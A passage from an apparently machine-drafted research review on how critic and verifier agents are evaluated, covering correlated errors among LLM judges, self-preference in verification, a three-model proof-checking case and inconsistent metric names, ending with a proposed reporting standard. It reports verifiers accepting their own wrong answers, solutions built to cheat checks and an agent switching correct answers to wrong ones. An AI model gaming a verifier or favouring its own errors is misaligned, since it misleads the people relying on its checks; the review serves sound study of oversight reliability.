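| Any critic flags it | 1% | 10% | 27% | 19% |
| At least two flag it | 10% | 15% | 3% | 6% |
| All three flag it | 49% | 34% | 0.1% | 5% |

Correlation hurts the any-flag rule mostly by raising its miss rate from 1% to 10%. A majority vote still beats a single critic on both measures in this example, but by much less than with independent critics.

Requiring unanimous approval gives the same result as the any-flag rule unless a critic abstains. Suppose each of three independent critics crashes on 10% of claims. If the any-flag rule ignores crashes, the system holds back 25% of sound claims and lets through 2% of faulty ones. If the unanimous rule counts a crash as a refusal to approve, the system holds back 47% of sound claims and lets through 0.6% of faulty ones. Developers should therefore report how they handle abstentions along with the voting rule.

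### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. The comparison covers question answering, but it suggests that two strong models may make the same mistakes when they act as critics.

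Other measures can give a lower figure for the same overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts matching wrong answers as a share of the cases where at least one model is wrong. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 40 questions, both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 6. The measure used by Kim and colleagues gives 60% (6 of 10), and this one gives 15% (6 of 40).

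Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. The labels came from 100 people per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which Kohli converts into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At the same average correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that would be expected from independent judges with the same accuracy.

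On two of Kohli's three datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points, and on the third they were nearly level. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Identifying the best model requires labelled data, so a majority vote may still be reasonable for a developer who has none.

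Newer and more accurate judges can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses on 400 items from RewardBench, a test for judges. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as it would be if their errors were independent. The three judges' votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

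Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels. Suppose several judges each have a true error rate of 5%, their errors are independent, and 3% of the labels are wrong. The judges will usually agree on the right answer to a mislabelled item, and all of them will be scored as wrong. The label errors alone would produce a measured correlation of 0.33. Experts should recheck the items that every judge gets "wrong" before a developer concludes that the judges share a blind spot.

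Combining strong and weak judges adds independent votes but doesn't always improve decisions. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading proprietary models and small open ones. Adding five open models to six proprietary ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% by themselves. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed group did best.

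The number of effective votes describes how much the judges' average verdict varies by chance. A developer can't use it to predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and has to compare voting rules on labelled examples instead. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 such examples to choose among plain majority voting, a 75% majority and two rules designed for correlated judges. They selected plain majority voting on all eight of their factuality datasets.

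Correlated votes also affect significance tests, because ten judges voting on 100 items don't provide 1,000 independent observations. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, differences were significant 79% of the time when every vote counted separately, but only 52% of the time when each item counted once.

These studies combine misses and false alarms into a single error rate, so none of their correlations can go directly into the formula for two critics' misses. That formula requires a correlation calculated only on faulty items.

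### Models checking their own work

The clearest evidence about misses comes from studies that measure how often verifiers accept wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares how models verify their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Verification improved accuracy most when the solver and verifier came from different families. The more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

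Self-checking during the original task may explain part of this. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking themselves in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A Qwen3 model has therefore usually already missed the errors that remain in its solution, so it can catch few of them in a second check.

A verifier can also favour its own errors when it isn't told who made them. *Verification Mirage* tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, with no indication of which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for lenient verifiers and for errors that all the models tended to accept, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its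 own. At those ratios, a verifier that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

When the verifier solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer, its new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. Asking the same model to check one specific visual detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative worked better. This check overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones. A critic that uses the same model can therefore add information if it collects new evidence.

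*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) instead tests whether models overlook an error because it appears in their own text. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The *blind spot* is the relative drop in correct final answers when the error is in the model's own reply. If a model recovered from 50% of the errors in the user's message and 20% of those in its own reply, its blind spot would be 60%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%.

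Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often already contained the information needed to correct the error. Models trained to reason step by step had a small blind spot or none, so the 64.5% figure shouldn't be applied to current reasoning models.

Tsui suggests that a multi-agent system may partly avoid a model's blind spot for errors in its own reply, because the critic receives the draft as someone else's message. The benefit seems limited for natural errors. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Verification Mirage* also presented answers in a fresh context, and its models still favoured their own errors. Moving the text to another agent can remove the blind spot, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

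### Whether different prompts on one model are enough

Some developers run one model under several prompts, such as a sceptic and an advocate, and treat the results as separate opinions. This is cheaper than maintaining several models, and the prompts can direct attention to different kinds of error, but they may not make the misses less correlated.

The evidence from judges is mixed. Hossain and colleagues' main group had five open models, each with two prompts. Errors from two prompts on the same model were less correlated than errors from different models on RewardBench (by 0.08), but more correlated on another dataset (by 0.19). Kohli found that rewording the prompt for all nine judges left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking them to reason step by step reduced it from 2.2 to 1.9. That experiment changed every judge's prompt at once, so it doesn't show what happens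 when one model receives several different prompts.

*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) proposes opposed prompts as a remedy for the problems of same-model criticism. Its system, VerifyAgent, runs three roles on DeepSeek-R1-32B. An Advocate looks for support for each claim in the literature, a Skeptic looks for weaknesses, and an Arbitrator decides whether the claim is supported, contested, refuted or unknown. Eze used 40 research hypotheses to compare VerifyAgent with a single critic and with a debate whose two sides had the same prompt structure.

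| | Opposed prompts | Same prompt structure | Single critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the two sides' claims | 0.852 | 0.918 | – |
| Claims marked as contested | 22.0% | 15.4% | 20.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 21.7% | – | 25.9% |

The opposed prompts produced more varied text (p = 6 × 10⁻⁸). Part of that difference comes from the design, because VerifyAgent reruns both roles whenever the similarity exceeds 0.85 and forbids them to repeat each other's claims. More varied text doesn't necessarily mean more errors caught, and a contested claim may be true. A single critic also marked nearly as many claims "contested" as the full system did.

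The difference in hallucination rates is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). It comes from an automatic comparison of claims with short extracts from paper abstracts, without expert labels. VerifyAgent's results therefore can't show whether opposed prompts raise recall or reduce shared misses. Eze also acknowledges not comparing the system with a group of different models.

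A direct test would give the same labelled errors, including the generator's own, to three pairs of critics: one model run twice with the same prompt, one model with two prompts, and two different models. Each pair would get the same number of calls. If two prompts on one model caught as many of the remaining errors as two models did, with no more false alarms, different prompts would be enough for that task.

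### Three verifiers on an open problem

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) give an unusually detailed record of several verifiers working together. Their system searches for a proof about error-correcting codes. Two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find the largest share of erased bits that a code can tolerate. That share is known to lie between 3/5 and 2/3, but its exact value is unknown, so results can't be checked against a correct answer.

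The researchers ran the system three times, with a different model writing the proofs each time. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. A coordinator read 37 attempts and forwarded the 12 that claimed a complete proof. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed each of those, and all three had to approve. The system recorded a crash or unreadable output as "not approved".

| Verifier | Approved | Rejected | Gave no judgement |
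|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Ten of the 36 reviews contained no judgement. In eight of these, the Claude verifier returned no readable output, and in two, the connection to the model failed. As a result, approval was impossible in 10 of the 12 verification events, however good the proof was. The runs otherwise finished normally, and the stored result looked the same as a unanimous rejection, so a count of rejections could wrongly include ten decisions that the system never made.

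The three attempts that Gemini approved all gave 2/3 as the answer, and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. Xu and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models blocked these approvals, and that any rule requiring more than one approval would have done the same. The result of a majority vote among the available verdicts is less clear, because Claude gave a judgement in only two events, which left at least one of the three attempts with one vote for and one against.

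The critiques also caused a problem after the review, because the system extracted *lemmas* from reviews as well as proofs. Lemmas are intermediate results that the system stores in a library for later agents to use. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from critiques of rejected attempts. In one case, a verifier pointed out that a calculation "gives p = 4/9, not 5/8", and the system stored this correction as a standalone result, without the faulty argument it referred to. Of the 1,469 answers the library returned to later agents, 174 cited at least one lemma from a critique.

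Critiques were the source of 26% of the lemmas. This figure doesn't measure how many of those lemmas are false, and some are true but trivial. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether these lemmas made later proofs worse, which would require running the system again without them. In the meantime, they suggest leaving critiques out of the library or labelling each lemma with the argument it was meant to refute.

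The study covers three runs on one open problem, and no expert ruled on the three contested approvals. In each case either GPT-5.4 or Gemini must have been wrong, but the record isn't enough to prove which. GPT-5.4 rejected everything it reviewed, and there were no known sound proofs to use as controls.

Self-preference is another possible explanation for the approvals. Ten of the 12 attempts came from the run in which Gemini wrote the proofs, so at least one of the three contested proofs that Gemini approved was its own. The study also has no baseline in which one model reviews the same attempt several times. If repeated Gemini reviews had rejected the contested proofs about as often as GPT-5.4 did, a second Gemini review would have been enough to block them.

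## How published evaluations differ, and whether any standard exists

A developer choosing a critic for the purifier pipeline can't use the published scores to tell which published critic catches the most errors, because the studies count different things and sometimes use the same name for opposite quantities.

### Six evaluations side by side

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tested a critic on 500 insurance cases. One agent reads a company's application and recommends whether to insure it. A second agent, running on the same model, lists faults in the recommendation, and the first revises it once before a human underwriter decides. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues evaluated the critics in their company's financial-analysis product on 522 sessions with real users.

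Two other studies test verifiers that check an agent's finished work against a rubric (a list of requirements in plain language). Dücker and colleagues built one called Gandalf, which opens the agent's files and runs its own checks. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, which also searches the log of the agent's actions and checks each piece of evidence against its source before using it.

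*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to write a program that accepts every valid solution to a task and rejects the rest. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or say that there isn't one.

| Evaluation | Unit | Positive class | Source of labels | Headline metric | False alarms measured? | Effect on the final result measured? |
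|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and Singh | Flag or case, depending on the measure | A real issue, or a recommendation to insure | Experienced underwriters | Catch rate; accuracy of decisions | Only as a share of flags | Yes |
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues | User session | A session that needed intervention | The critics' own rejections, plus users' disapproval | Share of sessions the user didn't reject | No | On one task |
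| Dücker and colleagues | Requirement | Unmet requirement | Two bankers and a senior reviewer | F1 | Yes | No |
| Sanayei and colleagues | Requirement, or planted fault with a clean control | Unmet requirement or fault | Human annotators; planted faults | F1; recall minus false alarm rate | Yes | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Proposed solution | Valid solution | The way each test case was built, checked by a reference program | Balanced accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 | Yes | No |
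| ProcessBench | Mathematical solution | Neither; both classes count equally | Human experts | Harmonic mean of two accuracies | Yes | No |

Only Roy and Singh compare final results with and without the critic on a whole test set. The critic raised recommendation accuracy from 92% to 96%, and the gain was much larger on complex cases (85% to 93%) than on simple ones (98% to 99%). But the study didn't test a second pass without the critic, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the criticism.

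The evidence from Vijayaraghavan and colleagues is weaker. On one invoice-matching task, their system found the right discrepancy in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven, and the two systems differ in many ways besides their critics. Another small test gave evidence in the same direction. When asked to verify five correct answers, the single agent changed three of them to wrong ones.

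Gandalf and Sauron could also supply the rewards for training other agents, but neither research team tested whether a more accurate verifier produces a better-trained agent.

### The same name for different quantities

"False positive" has at least three meanings in these studies. The next table also includes a figure from TRAIL, a set of 148 agent logs in which people marked the errors. Sanayei and colleagues used TRAIL as an additional test of Sauron. The figures from Yin and colleagues are for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 19 models they compared under the same conditions.

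| Published figure | What it counts | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and Singh: "false positive rate", 12% | Flags that pointed to no real issue, as a share of all flags | One minus precision |
| Roy and Singh: "false positives", 3.6% falling to 1% | Risky applications that the system recommended insuring, as a share of all cases | Missed risks |
| Yin and colleagues: "false-positive rate" on attacks, 7.4% | Solutions built to cheat the check that the verifier accepted | Miss rate |
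| Yin and colleagues: "true positive rate", 67.4% | Valid solutions that the verifier accepted | One minus the false alarm rate, if there are no abstentions |
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues: "false negative rate", 7.9% | Sessions that the user rejected, as a share of all sessions | None |
| Sanayei and colleagues: "location accuracy", 73% | Marked error locations that the verifier found | Recall |

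Yin and colleagues count a valid solution as a positive, so their "true positive rate" is the share of valid solutions that a verifier accepts. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers reject 94.6% of the invalid solutions but fail to accept about a third of the valid ones. Someone who read the true positive rate as the share of errors caught would wrongly conclude that these verifiers miss a third of all errors.

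Roy and Singh use "false positive" in two senses. In their section on the critic, it means an unnecessary warning, but in their main results it means a risky application that the system would have insured, which is the kind of mistake a warning should prevent. They report that the critic cut false positives by 72% (from 18 cases to 5), which a reader could easily mistake for a drop in unnecessary warnings.

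The term "location accuracy" in TRAIL can be misleading because the metric does not penalize wrong locations. A verifier that listed every location in the log would score 100%.

### Reconstructing the underwriting critic's flags

The critic flagged something in 45% of the 500 cases and averaged 2.3 flags in each of those, for a total of about 518 flags. Roy and Singh explain the 12% as roughly one spurious flag in eight, so about 62 flags were spurious and 456 were correct. If each correct flag found a different issue, the 87% catch rate implies about 524 real issues, of which the critic missed 68.

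Roy and Singh don't say how many sound statements the critic could have flagged, so readers can't calculate the false alarm rate. The rate would be 1.2% if each recommendation contained 10 sound statements and 6.2% if each contained two. It would be 12% only if there were about 518 sound statements in total, or roughly one per case, and a reasoned underwriting recommendation surely contains more than one.

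Roy and Singh also say that the critic raised false alarms in about 5% of cases (25). Even if every flag in those cases was spurious, at the average of 2.3 flags per case, they would account for only 58 of the 62.

The figures are more consistent with each other if they are calculated per case. If 12% of the 225 flagged cases were false alarms, that is 27 cases, or 5.4% of all 500. If the catch rate is also per case, about 228 cases had a real issue and 272 did not, which gives a false alarm rate of 10% (27 of 272). The published confidence interval for the catch rate (83% to 91%) also fits about 228 items better than 524. This reading is a guess and contradicts the paper's explanation, so the actual false alarm rate remains unknown.

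Only 78% of the critic's flags led to a revision, so the 91% "correction success rate" can't be a share of all flags. If it is a share of revisions, about 71% of all flags led to a successful correction.

The published figures for Sauron are enough to calculate its false alarm rate. On the rubric test, it had a precision of 94% and a recall of 97%, and about 30% of the requirements were unmet, which implies a false alarm rate of about 3%.

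### Errors intercepted in production

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that their system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. They count 392 of 522 sessions as having needed intervention. The critics forced a successful retry in 351 of those 392 (89.5%), and users rejected the result in the other 41.

The higher published figures include the 130 sessions in which the first attempt passed. For example, 90.8% of all sessions had succeeded after the code and chart critics, but those 130 sessions, a quarter of the total, had no error for a critic to intercept. The 7.9% "false negative rate" has the same flaw, because it divides the 41 rejected sessions by all 522. Dividing by the 392 sessions that needed intervention gives 10.5%.

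Even the 89.5% is uncertain, because nobody labelled the outputs independently. The study counts a retry as an intercepted error even if the critics rejected sound work, and counts a faulty analysis as a success if the user accepted it. Both make the critics look better than they are. Some users also rejected sound work because they disliked its style, which makes the critics look worse.

The missing labels matter most for the false alarm rate. Suppose all 130 first attempts that passed were sound. If 20 of the 351 interventions were mistaken, the critics would have rejected 20 of 150 sound first attempts, a false alarm rate of 13%. If 100 interventions were mistaken, the rate would be 43%.

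Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure false alarms and suggest using labelled data to do so. They also argue that retries are self-correcting, because a critic that wrongly rejects sound work will usually approve a later version. But the later version may be worse, and the retry still costs money. In the 392 sessions, 38.6% of the credits charged to customers paid for repeated attempts, and nobody knows how many of those attempts were necessary.

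### Different kinds of F1

ProcessBench calculates F1 from accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct solutions, instead of from precision and recall. The example critic's usual F1 was 0.43 on the batch with 50 faulty claims and 0.79 on the batch with 300, but its F1 by ProcessBench's formula is 0.85 on both.

ProcessBench's version doesn't change with the base rate, and a critic that flags everything scores zero, but it doesn't show how often a warning is wrong. ProcessBench is also stricter, because the model has to identify the first wrong step. If the example critic found that step in only 60% of the faulty items, its score would fall to 0.72.

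Dücker and colleagues and Sanayei and colleagues both use the standard F1 score with unmet requirements as the positive class, but their scores aren't directly comparable because the base rates differ. In the banking test, a verifier that marks every requirement as unmet gets an F1 of 0.504. In OpenClaw, a second test by Dücker and colleagues based on personal errands such as managing a calendar, the same verifier gets 0.747 because 59.6% of the requirements are unmet. Dücker and colleagues warn readers not to compare scores across the two tests.

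Two verifiers with the same F1 can differ in precision and recall. When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf written guidance about banking conventions, its recall rose by 2.4 points and its precision fell by 3.0 points, but its F1 barely changed.

An average can hide even larger differences. Yin and colleagues' models write a separate verifier for each of 222 tasks, and the headline figures are averages across those tasks. The researchers closely examined one batch of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers and found that between 68 and 75 of the 222 rejected every solution they saw, valid or not. Those verifiers produced more than 93% of the false rejections. Most of the others therefore accepted nearly all valid work, so an average of 67% describes neither group well.

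For example, one of the useless verifiers was written for a task about handling a bank customer's credit-card request. The model's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the task allows, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions, which contained that query. The model never included the query in its own tests, and it submitted the verifier without seeing it accept a complete solution.

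### The same verifiers in two tests

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with the four verifiers that Dücker and colleagues had studied. Both teams used personal-assistant tasks, so we might expect their results to agree.

| | Dücker and colleagues' OpenClaw test | Sanayei and colleagues' rubric test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements that are unmet | 59.6% | About 30% |
| F1 for marking everything as unmet | 0.75 | About 0.46 |
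| Gandalf | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Archipelago | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Autorubric was nearly as good as Gandalf in one test and much worse in the other. The tests differed in both the model used (Gemini 3 Flash in the first column, GPT-5.6 Sol in the second) and the evidence Autorubric received. Dücker and colleagues gave it the full record of the agent's run, while Sanayei and colleagues used its default setting, which provides only the agent's final response.

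Sanayei and colleagues also found that the evidence given to Autorubric greatly affected its accuracy. They planted 637 faults in agent runs and paired each with a clean control from the same run. With only the final response, Autorubric flagged 51% of the faulty versions and 68% of the clean ones. With the full log, it flagged 84% of the faulty versions and 13% of the clean ones.

The size of a verifier's lead can also depend on the test. On the ordinary rubric test, Sauron beat Gandalf by only 0.96 to 0.92. On the planted faults, Sauron caught 97% and flagged 2% of the clean controls, while Gandalf caught 52% and flagged 43%. Many of the planted faults were visible only in the log, which Gandalf doesn't read by default. When given the log, Gandalf caught 74% of the faults and flagged 7% of the clean controls. The planted-fault test fairly measures how well a verifier uses the log, but it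 doesn't show that Gandalf is close to guessing on ordinary work.

The software that runs the model also matters. When Yin and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.8 from their common setup to Anthropic's own coding tool, its score rose from 54.0 to 66.2. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's equivalent lowered its score from 52.9 to 26.2. Reasoning settings also differed between the setups, so the software may not be the only cause. Both changes are larger than the gap between the best and second-best models in the common setup.

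### What developers of AI scientists disclose

Outsiders could recalculate any of these measures if they had the verdicts, the labels and the material that the critic saw. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys how often developers of AI research systems release such evidence. A search of several paper databases found 125 different works, of which 35 were included after screening. One person read 26 of those in full and recorded seven features of each, including how the developers evaluated the system, what they released and whether they explained how they selected their results. Its percentages cover the 24 of these 26 works that describe systems that can run.

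Developers had released code for 20 of the 24 systems (83%), but random seeds or execution logs for only 9 (38%). Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap, because a reviewer can't reconstruct the run behind a claim from the code alone. They didn't test whether the released code works.

The sample is small, and some of the coding is uncertain. A second person recoded ten systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the entries about released material, but on only 50% to 60% of those about autonomy, novelty checks and selection of results. The second coder read only the abstracts, which often omit such details, so the low agreement may be due more to the abstracts than to errors by the first coder. The contrast between code and logs is the most reliable finding.

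Ding and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for authors and reviewers. They measured the first five items and propose the other three.

| Item | Minimum evidence | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Points where a human intervened | A list of them | 88% |
| Code | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Seeds or execution logs | Material for rerunning the work | 38% |
| Check that a result is new | The method and a sample of checks | 38% |
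| Number of attempts and selection of results | The number and the selection rule | 67% |
| Strength of the baseline | Its source and the effort spent tuning it | Not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | The evaluator is not the generator | Not measured |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | A record with a date | Not measured |

This is a useful disclosure standard, but it doesn't cover how well a critic works. The closest item is that a claim isn't accepted only by the system that produced it. An AI scientist could satisfy all eight items with a separate critic that approves everything.

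The logs would still help, because outside experts could use them to label the critic's verdicts. Dücker and colleagues released the agents' logs and files from their banking test along with the human labels, so anyone can run another verifier on the same material and calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Official standards

The six evaluations don't follow a common standard for testing critics, though one may still exist. At least one official document, the 2022 technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers part of the problem by describing how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers. A verifier that accepts or rejects each item is a two-class classifier, so its verdicts fall within the specification's general subject. Classification measures could provide a common definition of "false positive rate", but they can't show whether a critic gave the right reason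 or whether the generator acted on it.

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is broader and voluntary. Organisations that follow it choose measures suited to their risks and document their tests, so a developer could follow it and still publish a catch rate without a false alarm rate. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead tests whether chat systems give unsafe answers.

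None of these three was written specifically for critic agents. It is unclear whether newer work at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, or the engineering association IEEE covers these agents, so an official standard may exist.

### Why evaluations differ

Some of the differences are reasonable because the studies serve different purposes. A company wants to know how many bad reports reach its customers. A team that uses a verifier's verdicts to train agents also has to worry about the verifier rejecting valid but unusual solutions, because the agents would learn to avoid such solutions.

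Good labels are also expensive. Dücker and colleagues had two investment bankers judge every requirement and a senior reviewer settle disagreements, and their budget covered only 24 of the 100 available tasks. In a working product, users may approve or reject a result, but nobody labels every draft that a critic turned down.

Private data makes independent comparison harder. Dücker and colleagues didn't release their OpenClaw test, Sanayei and colleagues drew their main test from an internal collection, and Roy and Singh left the insurer's guidelines out of their published prompts.

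Developers also tend to evaluate their own verifiers on tests they have built or adapted. Gandalf has the highest F1 in both of its developers' tests, and Sauron comes first in all three of its developers' tests. Both may well be excellent, but developers know their verifier's strengths and may choose tests that suit it, even unintentionally. An independent test of both on the same unseen material would be stronger evidence.

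### Whether a standard is overdue or premature

The case for a standard now is strongest for metric names and reported counts. The formulas for recall and the false alarm rate are decades old, and using them consistently would require no new research. The underwriting study already has expert labels, so publishing a few more counts would probably have settled what its 12% means.

What counts as an error is much less settled. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 requirements on which Sauron disagreed with the human labels. In 62 of them, the disagreement was about how to read the requirement, not what the evidence showed. In 34 cases, for example, Sauron rejected work because of the literal wording or a single clause, while the annotators considered the requirement met overall. Standardizing a formula can't remove that kind of disagreement, and imposing a single strict reading could make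 critics less useful.

A universal pass mark would be premature for the same reason, and also because F1 depends on how common errors are in the test set. If a standard required an F1 of at least 0.70, a verifier that rejected everything would pass on OpenClaw and fail on the banking tasks.

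## What a common set of metrics would contain

Medicine has had a shared way of reporting test accuracy since 2003, when a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). It covers studies that compare a medical test with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the disease. Evaluations of critics similarly compare flags with expert labels. STARD only lists what authors should disclose and sets no pass mark, so it avoids the main objection to a universal standard for critics.

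### What STARD and STARD-AI require

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) contains the current list of 30 items, many of which apply to critics almost unchanged. Authors who follow it state what the test is for and describe both the test and the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat the study. They say whether they chose the cut-off for a positive result in advance, and whether the people reading the test already knew the reference result. They publish a table of test results against reference results and explain how they handled missing and unclear ones. The list also covers sample size, how severe the patients' disease was, confidence intervals and any harm from the test.

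STARD-AI applies the same approach to diagnostic studies that use AI. It appeared in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's entry for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argues that without such guidance, people can't easily judge the quality of these studies or compare their results. STARD-AI is for medical diagnosis, so it doesn't cover a critic that checks research reports.

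### Whether reporting guidelines work

Reporting has improved only slightly since the first version of STARD appeared in 2003. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 items after that version. The journal *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in 2017. Its papers reported an average of 15.1 of 29 items in 2015 and 16.3 in 2019, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022). *Radiology* made the checklist mandatory in 2016, and its median rose from 18.0 items in 2015 to 19.5 in 2019, according to *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023). Neither study had a control group, so the guideline may not have caused these gains.

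Some of the checklist items that matter most for critics remained rare in *Radiology* papers even after the checklist became mandatory. The share of papers with a diagram of how patients moved through the study rose from 38% to 96%. But in 2019, only 3 of 27 papers included the table comparing test results with reference results, and only 6 explained how they handled unclear results.

Randomised trials suggest that a checklist helps when an expert compares it with the text. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal research. The journal asked half of the authors for a completed checklist but didn't compare the answers with the manuscripts. Only one of 38 items improved, and no published paper in either group met all 38. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*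 (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials in which journals reminded peer reviewers of ten important items. The reminders made no clear difference across 421 published articles.

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), an expert checked eight reporting items in each manuscript and asked authors for whatever was missing. These manuscripts adequately reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, compared with 5.7 under ordinary peer review. The trial covered only 24 manuscripts at one journal, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

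Giving authors a template while they write might also help, but the evidence is inconclusive. In a trial by Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025, *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*), authors with a template fully reported 57% of items, compared with 50% for those without one. Only 37 of the 130 participants returned a manuscript, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

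A common form for critics would therefore need checking. A program could recalculate every rate from the raw counts, which would expose contradictions like those in the underwriting study, but an expert would still have to judge whether the labels were sound.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Bossuyt and colleagues point out that a medical test's accuracy varies with the patients and the setting. A critic's accuracy also varies with the material it reviews, and it can change whenever the developer updates the critic's model. Updates to the generator can change the number and kind of errors the critic has to catch. A critic's results should therefore include the date and exact version numbers, and the developer should rerun at least part of the test after each update to either agent.

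A critic's warnings can also lead to changes in the draft under review. By the second round of review, the easy errors may be gone and new ones may have appeared, so recall in that round isn't comparable with recall on the original drafts.

STARD covers harm to patients from the test itself, but it wasn't designed to measure what happens after a warning. Measuring that requires a study closer to a clinical trial, such as the matched-baseline comparison described earlier.

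### A proposed minimum report

The following list is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. It uses STARD's approach to accuracy and adds measures of how warnings affect the final result.

| Entry | What the developer states | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Critic and evidence | Model version, prompt, tools, test date, and which sources and logs the critic sees | Applying an old model's score to a new one, or a full-log score to a critic that sees only the text |
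| Unit and positive class | What counts as one item, and whether "positive" means faulty or sound | Taking the share of sound work accepted for the share of errors caught |
| Raw counts | Flags, passes and abstentions for faulty and sound items | Taking the share of flags that are wrong for the share of sound items flagged |
| Recall by kind and severity | Errors caught out of all errors of each kind, and out of the serious ones | Assuming that a critic good at invented citations is also good at causal claims |
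| False alarm rate | Flags on clean controls | Admiring the recall of a critic that flags everything |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right, with the base rate | Expecting the precision from an error-filled test in a pipeline with few errors |
| Localisation | Share of flags on faulty items that identify the actual fault | Counting a lucky objection as a catch |
| Abstentions | How often the critic gives no verdict, and what the system then does | Treating crashes as rejections, or leaving them out |
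| Uptake, repair and harm | Warnings that change the output, errors fixed and sound items spoiled | Assuming that every correct warning leads to a repair |
| Gain over a matched baseline | Final results with the critic and with the same budget spent differently | Crediting criticism with the benefit of a second attempt |
| Cost | Money, tokens or time per item, and per error removed | Overlooking the price of a small improvement |
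| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals and the range over repeated runs | Mistaking a lucky run for a better critic |

### The form filled in for two critics

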